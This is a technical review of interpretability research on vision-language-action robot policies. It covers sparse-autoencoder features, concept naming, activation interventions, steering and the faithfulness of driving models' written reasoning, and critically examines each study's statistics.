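Swann and colleagues first checked by hand whether features were interpretable, meaning that they were active during an event or visual state that a person could identify. Of 120 randomly chosen features, 95 were interpretable. A feature that is active only in one particular kitchen also meets this definition, but its meaning is of no use anywhere else. The researchers therefore also distinguished general features, which respond to the same kind of event in many episodes (recorded attempts at a task), from memorised ones, which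 respond to a particular episode, scene or narrow variant of a task.

They described each feature by four statistics:

- Episode coverage is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once.
- Onset count is how often it switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes where it is active.
- Activation magnitude is its peak value in an episode, averaged in the same way.
- Relative run length is how long it stays on each time, as a share of the episode.

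If a feature is on during steps 20 to 29 and 60 to 69 of a 100-step episode, it has two onsets and a relative run length of 0.1. The researchers labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features for each of two datasets and fitted a logistic regression to them. For LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the result was

s = −4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × magnitude − 0.36 × run length

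The probability that the feature is general is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). With two onsets, a coverage of 0.8, a magnitude of 0.5 and a run length of 0.1, s is 1.24 and the probability is 78 percent.

Applied to all layers that they examined, the classifiers gave these results:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Features classified | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal (10 tasks) | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |
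| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO (40 tasks) | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 backbone, DROID (real robots, many scenes) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |

Some of the few general features are easy to recognise. One in the LIBERO model switches on in over 99 percent of episodes, when the robot grasps or places an object. One in the DROID model marks the transitions between parts of a task, and it switched on 16 times while a robot moved eight bottles.

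### How far to trust the shares

The classifier matched the hand labels with 100 percent accuracy on LIBERO and 96.7 percent on DROID when each example was held out in turn. These results are less impressive than they sound because the researchers left out ambiguous features and labelled the rest partly by their statistics, which the classifier then used to predict the labels.

The classifier also has a strong bias against events that happen once per episode. If the feature from the worked example switched on exactly once in every episode of the dataset, its coverage would be perfect, yet s would fall to −0.29 and the classifier would label it memorised. Swann and colleagues report a real feature that is active in the robot's starting pose in 73 percent of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene or task. The formula gives it a 27 percent chance of being general. A DROID feature for grasping metal,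 glass, paper or plastic lids is also classified as memorised, partly because most episodes don't involve a lid. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their figures probably understate the number of general features.

They suggest using the shares for comparison, and conclude that larger and more diverse fine-tuning data produces more general features. But LIBERO and DROID have separate classifiers. For a feature with 1.5 onsets, a coverage of 0.6, and a magnitude and run length of 0.1, the LIBERO classifier gives a 43 percent chance of being general and the DROID classifier gives 66 percent. Some difference is reasonable because covering 60 percent of a more varied dataset is harder, but part of the gap between the 2.6 and 10.8 percent shares may come from the classifiers. OpenVLA and π0.5 share a classifier but differ in architecture as well as data. The paper is also inconsistent about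 which set of LIBERO tasks OpenVLA was fine-tuned on.

Comparisons within DROID avoid the problem of separate classifiers. As π0.5 was fine-tuned for longer, coverage fell and run length rose, both signs of memorisation. Knowledge insulation, a technique that protects the backbone from damage during fine-tuning, appeared to reverse the trend. But the differences in the classifier's output were small. The median probability that a feature was general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 training steps to 0.181 after 90,000, and was 0.206 with knowledge insulation.

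### Testing a name on new episodes

Ahmed and colleagues argue that Swann and colleagues found a low share of general features because of how they built and labelled their SAEs. Swann and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens at each time step and trained the SAE on the averages. Ahmed and colleagues' method, MIND, encodes every token separately and uses four times as many features as the layer has neurons.

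MIND also replaces hand labelling with a fixed list of concepts, drawn up before anyone looks at the activations. State concepts describe the present, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". MIND uses precision and recall, the two parts of the F1 score, to judge whether a concept fits a feature. Precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's frames on which the feature fires.

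Suppose a feature fires on 200 frames, and the gripper is about to close in 190 of them. If the full dataset has 1,000 frames in which the gripper is about to close, the name "gripper closing next" has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.19. If the gripper is near the bowl in 150 of the 200 frames, the name "gripper near the bowl" has a precision of only 0.75. MIND requires a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05, so only "gripper closing next" qualifies. When several names qualify, MIND picks the one with the highest recall.

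"Firing" can mean any activation above zero, or only activations above 10, 20 or 30 percent of the feature's maximum. Weak activations often occur in unrelated situations. If the same feature fires on 400 frames when weak activations count, and the gripper is about to close in 310 of them, precision drops to 0.78. The name then fails at that threshold. MIND tests all four thresholds and includes the chosen one in the name.

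The name must then pass again on episodes that weren't used to choose it. For example, if the feature fires on 60 new frames and the concept is true in 51 of them, its precision is 0.85, which is too low to keep the name. The feature must also fire at least 50 times across at least five episodes, with no more than half of the firings in any one episode. For OpenVLA, the new episodes covered eight unseen starting arrangements of the nine tasks used for fitting, plus a tenth task.

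If a feature keeps the same name, that is strong evidence that the named concept applies when the feature fires. It is much weaker evidence that the feature fires when the concept applies, because a feature with a recall of 0.05 does not fire in 95 percent of those cases.

### Neurons and random directions as controls

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the SAE was needed by applying the same rule to other candidates. Neurons, raw activation coordinates and random directions in OpenVLA produced no lasting names, and neither did an SAE trained on a copy of the model with untrained weights.

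The controls did better on the other policies. The table shows how many different concepts had a lasting name, with ranges over tasks, random starts or the sign of a coordinate:

| Policy and task | SAE features | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
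| π0.5 backbone, real robot, stove task | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 backbone, real robot, cup task | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The SAE leads throughout the table, but on the bell task a random direction does nearly as well as some of the SAEs. Ahmed and colleagues explain that many directions in an action expert track the movement it is about to produce, so concepts about upcoming movements are easy to find. Concepts about the robot's state are harder to find, and the SAE's lead is widest for these. In π0.5's action expert on the real robot, the SAE yielded no names at the first step of computing an action, while raw coordinates yielded four on each task.

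### Clamping and failure detection

Naming a feature after a concept shows only that the two occur together, so Ahmed and colleagues also clamped features at 1.5 times their maximum while OpenVLA controlled the arm. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Clamping other features or random directions raised it by at most 0.08. For the other two concepts, both downward movements, the share rose from about 0.35 to 0.68 and 0.54.

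Some clamped features may not have had a lasting name, because when no feature with one was available for a concept, the researchers used the best-matching feature if its precision was above 0.5. In π0.5, clamping the feature named for movement along +x had the reverse effect, lowering the share of such steps from 0.36 to 0.06. The name gave the correct axis, but using it to steer the robot would have moved the arm in the wrong direction.

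MIND also uses the named features to detect failures. It tracks whether each feature is on, how much of the recent past it has been on, and how often it has switched. A classifier turns this record into a failure score, which is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen success. On π0.5 in simulation, the AUROC was 0.991 with named features and 0.988 with raw activations. With 77 failures and 88 successes, that difference is too small to favor either. The false alarm rate was 3 percent with named features and 6 percent with raw activations, a difference of only two or three episodes.

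The tie shows that keeping only the named features loses little information about failure. It doesn't test whether the names are right, because shuffling them wouldn't change the failure score. On the real robot, neither version was clearly better than chance in the main test, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.74.

### What the two groups disagree about

Ahmed and colleagues say that their approach extracts many general features, but their counts for OpenVLA look similar to the earlier ones. In each set of tasks, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names. That is at most 59 of 16,384 features, or 0.4 percent, the same share of OpenVLA's features that Swann and colleagues classed as general. The figures aren't directly comparable, because an unnamed feature isn't necessarily memorised; its concept may just be missing from the list.

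The two groups also measure different things. Coverage and onset count measure how widely a feature fires, while precision measures how often the named condition holds when it fires. Suppose a feature fires whenever the gripper closes, but only in one of MIND's nine fitting tasks. Its precision is 1, and if the tasks have equally many closing frames, its recall is 0.11. It would keep its name when the objects in that task start in new positions, although Swann and colleagues would probably class it as "memorised" because its coverage is only 11 percent. Only the tenth task, which MIND didn't use for fitting, would show that the name fails in other tasks. But OpenVLA had been fine-tuned on all ten, so even this test doesn't show how features behave in situations that are new to the policy.

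Averaging over tokens could still matter a lot. If a quantity appears on only one of 768 tokens, averaging shrinks it by a factor of 768, while the background, which fills many image patches, keeps most of its strength. An SAE trained on averages may therefore learn mostly about scenes. However, when Swann and colleagues also tried separate tokens, the features were less interpretable, with fewer than ten general ones per layer. But they still merged all the patches of each camera image into one vector, and they suspect they had too little data. Grant and colleagues find that the effect of averaging depends on the architecture.

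A fair test, which nobody has published, would train both kinds of SAE on the same activations, with the same number of features and the same number active at a time. Researchers would then apply both labelling methods to every feature, using tasks and scenes absent from the policy's training. If averaging is the cause, Swann and colleagues' classifier should label many more features as general in the SAE trained on separate tokens. If the dispute is mainly about definitions, many features with lasting names should have low coverage.

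### Predictive, reactive and memorised features

*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) shows how much the shares depend on the classifier. It compares VLA models with world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. It divides general features into reactive ones, which respond to what is happening now, and predictive ones, which carry information about later states or actions. Its classifier uses Swann and colleagues' four statistics and three new ones: how well a feature's direction matches later activations, how likely the feature is to stay active, and how well it predicts upcoming actions.

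The shares for some of the models on LIBERO were:

| Model | Features taken from | Memorised | Reactive | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | current observation | 64.1% | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| X-VLA (VLA) | current observation | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos (world-action) | predicted future | 80.0% | 14.1% | 5.9% |
| VLA-JEPA (world-action) | predicted future | 59.8% | 23.3% | 16.9% |
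| LingBot-VA (world-action) | predicted future | 5.0% | 41.8% | 53.2% |

Swann and colleagues had classed 97 percent of π0.5's backbone features on LIBERO as memorised, compared with 64 percent here. The studies used different layers, recordings and classifiers. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, Mai and colleagues got 95.5 percent for the same type of model.

LingBot-VA, which imagines future images before it acts, has by far the largest share of features classed as predictive. Its design would suggest this, but the evidence is shaky. It was tested on only ten LIBERO tasks, while the other models were tested on forty, and high coverage is easier to reach with fewer tasks. Its features' average match with later activations was slightly negative. Its features stay on for long periods, which the classifier counts in favour of "predictive" but Swann and colleagues count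 as a sign of memorisation. One of the new statistics, the chance of staying active, can't exceed 1, but the published averages for two of the seven models on LIBERO are above 20, so the calculation probably contains an error. Mai and colleagues describe their labels as weak and their evidence as associative.

### Features with several dimensions

All these studies assume that one concept corresponds to one direction. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on MolmoBot, a VLA model trained in simulation, by moving one thing at a time and recording how the activations changed. The gripper's position filled a three-dimensional region. Three dimensions were enough to recover the position, explaining 92 percent of the variance, and adding more didn't help. When the wrist turned, the activations traced an open arc, probably because the joint can't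 turn all the way round.

The model encodes distance to the target, a single number, along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for distances under 15 centimetres and one for 15 to 70. Removing 32 directions that carried the long distances made the long distances unreadable but left the short ones largely intact. The split may exist because a robot needs only a rough distance while it approaches an object but a precise one when it grasps.

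An SAE can represent an arc only by covering it with several features, each active on one stretch. A feature that fires when the wrist is between 40 and 60 degrees might look memorised because few episodes include that angle, and MIND would not name it unless its list had a matching concept. Such splitting may be common, since MIND's failure detector for π0.5 used 4,425 named features for only 31 concepts, about 140 per concept.

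Block-sparse featurizers avoid the splitting by making each feature a small group of directions, usually three, that switch on and off together. The length of the group's activation shows how strongly a concept is present, and its position within the group shows the concept's value. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compared them with SAEs on about 52 million activations per layer, without averaging over tokens. For a fair comparison, each method could have 63 directions active at once, either as 21 groups of three or as 63 single features. In the middle and later layers, the best single group predicted quantities such as gripper position and task progress better than the best single SAE feature did. Some advantage is expected, because a group provides three numbers to predict from and an SAE feature provides only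 one. SAEs did better on some other measures, including how well certain interventions carried over to new scenes.

One group in π0.5 is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. In the researchers' own recordings, it fired on 56 of 81 recovery steps and none of 25 successful grasps (precision 1, recall 0.69). However, they had used recordings of this kind to find the group. In the full DROID dataset, it flagged 6.5 percent of episodes. If that were its episode coverage, it would count as memorised under Swann and colleagues' DROID formula unless it switched on more than twice per episode. But failed grasps are rare in demonstrations by competent operators, so even a perfect recovery feature would have low coverage.

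## Does the robot act through what was found inside it?

A feature that fires when a robot recovers from a failed grasp may help produce the recovery or only accompany it. Grant and colleagues found that a policy can contain information it doesn't always act on. A linear probe on the late layers of each VLA model they studied classified the kind of instruction the model had received with over 99 percent accuracy. Yet when they gave π0.5 the words "do not" followed by the task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 rollouts.

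The instruction matters more when the scene allows several tasks. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6 to 5.8 percent on tasks that share one scene. It fell less, from 91.0 to 31.6 percent, on tasks where the visible objects better indicate what to do.

To find out whether a policy uses the information it contains, researchers change activations in a closed loop, while the robot runs:

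- They replace a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, to see whether it preserves what the policy needs.
- They suppress or amplify a feature, to see whether behaviour changes as expected. MIND's clamping and the edits to the Sokoban agent's plans are examples.
- They insert activations recorded in another rollout, to see which rollout's behaviour the robot follows.

### Success rate under reconstruction

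Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenVLA and on both parts of π0.5. They then ran each policy on the simulated LIBERO tasks with one layer's activations replaced by their reconstruction:

| Part of the model | Variance explained | Normal success rate | Success rate under reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
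| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 0.963–0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 0.959–0.997 | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models output actions. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens and chooses each token from 256 bins. If "move left" scores 5.02 and "stay still" scores 5.00, an error of 0.03 can make the model choose "stay still" instead. The same error would only slightly shift the action of a model that outputs continuous numbers. Failed OpenVLA rollouts typically collapsed to near-zero actions. The arm then stayed still, so the next image was the same and the policy did not start moving again.

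Results from a variant called OpenVLA-OFT support this account. It has the same backbone but outputs continuous actions, and Grant and colleagues found that it still averaged 80.1 percent success under reconstruction, compared with 95.4 percent normally. But it also plans eight steps at a time, so the output format isn't the only difference.

An SAE can also explain most of the variance in a policy's activations while losing information that affects the robot's actions. Suppose one activation coordinate has a variance of 999 and another has a variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs only the first explains 99.9 percent of the variance, even if the second determines when the gripper closes.

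A high success rate under reconstruction can also be uninformative. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 randomly chosen active features at once from layer 16 of π0.5's backbone, success rates changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Doing the same at layer 0 lowered them by 15.5 to 89.8 points. The policy apparently depends very little on layer 16, so it would probably tolerate a poor reconstruction there.

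### Averaging over tokens

Grant and colleagues used the same test to find out whether an SAE can work on the average of a layer's action tokens. In the averaged version, the SAE reconstructs one vector and writes it to every token position. The success rates on LIBERO were:

| Model | Normal | SAE on separate tokens | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
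| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

For π0.5, the averaged SAE explained more than 95 percent of the variance in its input, but averaging had already removed the differences between the 50 tokens that make up a planned movement.

The damage seems to come mainly from overwriting the differences between tokens. When the researchers instead added the SAE's change to the original activations, success with the averaged SAE rose from 0 to 73.3 percent in one test of OpenVLA-OFT and from 3.3 to 100 percent in one test of X-VLA. They have no such result for π0.5. The collapse therefore shows that π0.5 needs distinct tokens, but not that features learned from averages are meaningless.

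### Ranking features by events

Closed-loop tests are too slow to run on thousands of features, so Jin and colleagues first look for features that change at important moments:

1. They reduce the path of the robot's hand to the fewest points that straight lines can connect without straying too far from the real path. These keyframes usually fall where the movement changes, about four to seven times per rollout.
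2. Within each task, they group keyframes with similar images, robot states and timing. They keep a group as an event only if it appears in at least half of the rollouts.
3. They score each feature by how closely its activation around these keyframes follows a spike, a step up or a step down.

Constant activation does not raise the score, which uses a window of five steps on either side of the keyframe. In a simplified example with two steps on either side, a feature that rises from 0 to 1 at the keyframe scores 1.10, while one that stays at 5 scores 0.

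They compared this event-aligned ranking with rankings by average activation near events and by average activation over the whole task. A random choice among the remaining active features served as the baseline. To test a feature, they multiplied its activation by α, where 0 removes it and 1 leaves it unchanged:

h′ = h + (α − 1) z d

Here h is the activation vector, z the feature's activation and d its direction. The table shows the average success rate when they removed one feature at a time for the whole rollout:

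| Part of the model | No edit | Event-aligned | Active near events | Active all task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.7–96.7% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

The event-aligned ranking is clearly best only on OpenVLA. Its lead there probably isn't due to larger edits, because the other two rankings pick features with higher average activation, and removing those did less harm. In π0.5's backbone no single feature matters much, while in its action expert almost any strongly active feature is essential.

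The selected features don't seem specific to the events used to select them. When Jin and colleagues suppressed OpenVLA features, the success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points on the task whose event was used to select them and by 17.3 points on a different task. In π0.5's action expert, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. Many of these features probably contribute to movements that all the tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

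Random features are also a weak baseline, because removing a feature that is rarely active changes very little. In a fairer test, the researchers made edits of equal size along different directions in the last layer of π0.5's action expert. Success fell from 99.0 percent to 77.0 percent for the selected SAE feature, 79.5 percent for a principal component (a direction of high variance) and 89.0 percent for a random direction. The SAE feature reduced success only slightly more than the principal component did, and the random direction had almost half the SAE feature's effect. On OpenVLA, similar edits made no measurable difference.

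Success rates also don't measure changes in how a robot does its task. Amplifying one feature by 1.5 made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and all 30 attempts succeeded. But that feature came from the random sample, and the researchers chose it after testing six. In a later test on new starting positions, amplifying an event-aligned feature increased the lift by only 0.9 centimetres, and amplifying it under an unrelated instruction didn't increase the lift.

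### The override rate

Grant and colleagues make a much larger change. They record the action expert's activations while the robot does task A, then insert them at every step while the robot is given the scene and instruction for task B. The robot might look for the cup in the new scene if the activations represented a goal such as "pick up the cup", but it would repeat the movements from task A if they represented a path. The study covers six models and more than 420,000 rollouts.

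The override rate measures which task the robot's actions resemble. At each step, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between the robot's action and the actions recorded in normal rollouts of A and B. It is 1 if two actions point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The difference is

Δ = cos(action, action in A) − cos(action, action in B)

The override rate is the share of steps with Δ above 0.05, after leaving out ties, which are steps where Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Suppose that task A always requires moving right, (1, 0), and task B always requires moving forward, (0, 1):

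| Robot's action | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Δ | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | A |
| (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |
| (1.04, 1) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 | tie |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 | tie |
| (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | B |

Without ties, the override rate is 2 out of 3, or 67 percent. A second version keeps all steps and counts those with Δ above 0, which gives 3 out of 5, or 60 percent.

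The treatment of ties matters a great deal for some models:

| Model | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties | Success on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Only π0.5 has a rate close to 100 percent under both versions. SmolVLA's two rates are identical because Grant and colleagues scored whole rollouts for that model and allowed no ties. For X-VLA and GR00T, the version with ties also compares the hand's velocity instead of the action. When they used actions for X-VLA, the rate with ties was 39.5 percent. The paper defines the rate over steps but describes π0.5's 99.6 percent as a share of 1,968 episodes.

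The difference between π0.5 and SmolVLA is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. SmolVLA's 52.1 percent combines a rate of 78.6 percent for insertions into its action expert with a rate of 25.6 percent for insertions into its vision-language part. The π0.5 figure comes from the action expert alone, so it is fairer to compare it with the 78.6 percent. The intervention on SmolVLA was also weaker, because the researchers replaced only the output of a sublayer and left the rest of the activation intact.

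### Are motor programs tied to coordinates?

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 uses coordinate-bound motor programs, which are internal computations that replay a learned path through fixed positions in the workspace. They tested this on a real UR10e arm by inserting activations from another task. The arm then pursued that other task in all 26 rollouts in one direction of transfer and in 18 of 26 in the other. With random activations of the same size, it did so in 1 of 48.

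The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper on empty air or another block, and then released.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers replaced the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, after which the network does almost nothing except output the action. They also reused the random noise from which π0.5 starts each action, and they report that this combination exactly reproduces the recorded action in simulation. The arm was in effect replaying recorded commands, so even a policy that tracked objects perfectly would have missed a moved object. Without the inserted activations, the policy reached for the object in its new place.

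In a cited benchmark, moving the objects lowered π0.5's success rate from 92–98 percent to 8–38 percent. This behavioural result is better evidence that π0.5 depends on familiar positions, but it doesn't show which internal computation is responsible.

Their most convincing intervention acts much earlier in the network. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added a single direction, computed from the true instruction, at layer 2 of π0.5's backbone. The robot completed the instructed task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 12 with no edit, 6 with a random direction and 2 with the direction for another task. The later layers still had to compute the movement from the camera images, so the edit supplied a goal rather than a recorded path. The researchers haven't tested whether the edit can override a competing instruction.

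*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) also inserts activations from other runs. It uses them to find where changes in wording affect the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

### Edits outside the normal range

A common objection is that large edits create activations the network never produces on its own. The network's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works, just as a pendulum policy's response to an impossible angle reveals little about how it balances the pendulum.

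The inserted activations are unusual. Grant and colleagues measured how far they lie from normal ones, using a distance that accounts for how much activations usually vary in each direction. At layer 16, the average distance was 46.9 for inserted activations and 18.0 for natural ones, and only 0.4 percent of the inserted activations fell within the range that covers 95 percent of natural ones. The reference data for this comparison excluded the source tasks. Including them narrowed the gap, with average distances of 32.9 for inserted activations and 20.0 for natural ones.

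Random directions were at least as far from normal but gave an override rate of 45.5 percent, which is about chance. So being outside the normal range isn't enough to make the robot follow another task. This control rules out only one explanation for the override, and it doesn't show that the network computes its usual actions in the same way.

Weaker edits help to separate disruption from redirection. The researchers mixed the inserted activations with the robot's own in different proportions:

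| Share of inserted activations | Rollouts that followed task A | Success on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| 25% | 11.4% | 54.3% |
| 50% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| 75% | 100% | 14.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% |

At 25 percent, success on task B had already fallen by almost half, but few rollouts followed task A. A lower success rate can therefore mean only that the edit disrupted the policy.

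How long an edit lasts also affects the result. Jin and colleagues removed a feature from π0.5's action expert in rollouts that would otherwise have succeeded. The success rate was 16.7 percent when they removed it throughout and 71.1 percent when they removed it only during the last 30 steps. During a long edit, the robot also reaches positions it would otherwise rarely visit, so its camera images become unfamiliar too.

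The objection is strongest against tests where removing a feature just makes the robot fail. It is much weaker when a small edit produces a specific, predicted change, the rest of the task still works, and edits of equal size in other directions don't have the same effect.

### Steering speed and height

Steering experiments aim for this kind of specific change. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered robots with single neurons, which needs no extra training data. In the layers they studied, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by the neuron's activation:

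output = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

They interpret each vector wᵢ by listing the words it makes most likely. To slow a robot down, they pick 10 or 20 neurons whose words relate to slowness and fix their activations at a chosen value.

In simulation, activating "fast" neurons in OpenVLA produced movements 27.7 percent larger on average than activating "slow" ones did. On a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, a related model, activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and activating the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Activating the "high" or "fast" neurons had little effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast.

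In the speed test on the real arm, the researchers computed what the steered policy would have done at each step, but the arm carried out the unsteered actions, so the test was not closed-loop. The result shows that the neurons change individual actions, but it does not show that the robot would finish its task more slowly.

The method may not extend to other concepts. Jin and colleagues tried it with neurons associated with red and yellow, on a real robot that had to approach chips of one colour or the other. The effects overlapped with those of random vectors, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

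### Observers and controllers

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between observable and controllable quantities. A quantity is observable at a layer if a single function can read it from the activations for every input. It is controllable if a single editing rule can bring it into a target range for every input. A quantity can be observable without being controllable, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed but moving the needle won't change the speed.

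Their observer is a linear probe, which predicts a quantity as W·x + b from the average activation x. If the prediction is above the permitted maximum, the controller adds the smallest vector that corrects it:

u = (maximum − prediction) × W / ‖W‖²

Suppose that W = (0.3, 0.4), the predicted lift is 0.16 metres, and the maximum is 0.10 metres. Then u = −0.06 × (0.3, 0.4) / 0.25 = (−0.072, −0.096), which lowers the prediction to 0.10 metres. The controller adds the same vector to every token, so it preserves the differences between tokens that π0.5 needs. The controller does nothing if the prediction is already in range.

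The observers estimated the hand's position well, explaining 81 to 100 percent of the variance across models and datasets, but they were less accurate for upcoming actions. In a 2026 workshop abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues described OpenVLA's action-related quantities as poorly separable by linear methods. The current paper instead reports linearly readable information in all four models tested, including OpenVLA.

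The correction guarantees only that the observer's prediction falls in the target range, so the researchers also measured what the robot did. The table shows how often π0.5 made the desired choice, with the neuron vectors of Häon and colleagues as one of the alternatives:

| Desired choice | No change | Reworded instruction | Neuron vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
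| Mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are large effects on the robot's behaviour. The real-robot tasks had 50 rollouts per method, so a method with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. For the blender and the oven, the researchers counted only whether the robot handled the object successfully, not whether it finished the task. The baselines don't include a random direction of the same size.

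Successful steering doesn't require understanding the policy. In the same study, directly limiting the commanded movement also worked well for keeping the lift within bounds, without using any information from inside the network. The controller's results show that its direction can influence the choice of grasp, but not that π0.5 normally uses that direction to choose.

### Reasoning that the robot writes down

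Some VLA models write out their reasoning before they act. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that such text can improve a robot's performance without describing how it chose its action, so reading the text may not replace probing the model. They studied driving models that write a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre, such as "keep lane", before outputting a path for the car.

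Reasoning can be faithful in two ways. It is mechanistically faithful if the action really depends on it. For example, if someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text, the car's path should turn right even though the camera image hasn't changed. Reasoning is behaviourally faithful if its parts are consistent with one another, with the scene and with the path. Behavioural faithfulness is easier to measure because the measurement requires no intervention.

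Foutter and colleagues check five pairs for consistency, such as the scene and its description or the justification and the path, and count the reasoning as consistent only if all five pass. They argue that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness, since a model could choose its path directly from the image and write reasoning to match.

Even the claim that consistency is necessary needs an extra assumption, because a model's words could control its path and still contradict it. This would happen if the model always turned right because it had written "turn left". The strict definition also requires the path to depend only on the written manoeuvre. That is too demanding for real driving, where the path must also follow the bend of the road, which "keep lane" doesn't specify.

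A separate model, trained to detect inconsistencies, provided a reward for training the driving model. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4 percent of the resulting model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4 percent for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The path error was about 4 percent higher with the inconsistency reward. The language model Gemini labelled the detector's training data and also evaluated the final outputs, so the evaluation may favour this method.

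To test whether the models' reasoning and planned paths respond to danger, the researchers edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one scene, the model trained only on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. The model trained for consistency responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6 percent of scenes (about five), against 4.6 percent (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes.

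The hazard test changes the image and lets the model write new reasoning. The text and the path could each respond to the hazard independently, so correct responses in both don't show that the car brakes because of what the model wrote. Overwriting the manoeuvre in the text while keeping the image fixed would test that link directly.

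## Do explanations help people predict and correct a policy?

An explanation can pass automated checks of fidelity or consistency and still leave an engineer unable to predict what the robot will do next. Finding out whether it helps requires experiments in which people have to use it.

In many studies, researchers only ask participants whether they found an explanation satisfying or trust the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that these ratings are opinions and may depend on who is asked and how the questions are worded. They want researchers to measure actionability, an explanation's ability to change what people do.

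### Tasks for debugging and teamwork

Gyevnar and Towers propose tasks for two purposes, debugging an agent and working alongside one. On the pendulum, they might look like this:

| Task | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Which way will the motor push? | Sometimes easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a long rollout |
| Identify the goal | Did training reward balancing the rod or spinning it? | Needs a separate policy for each goal |
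| Identify the sub-goal | Is the policy gathering speed or catching the rod? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Change the action | What change of angle would reverse the push? | The smallest change is costly to compute |
| Complete a task together | How long does the rod stay up if a person shares the motor? | The team may succeed without the explanation |
| Avoid conflict | How often do the two push in opposite directions? | Hard to measure in realistic tasks |

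Researchers can also record response time in any of these tasks, though it is a noisy measure.

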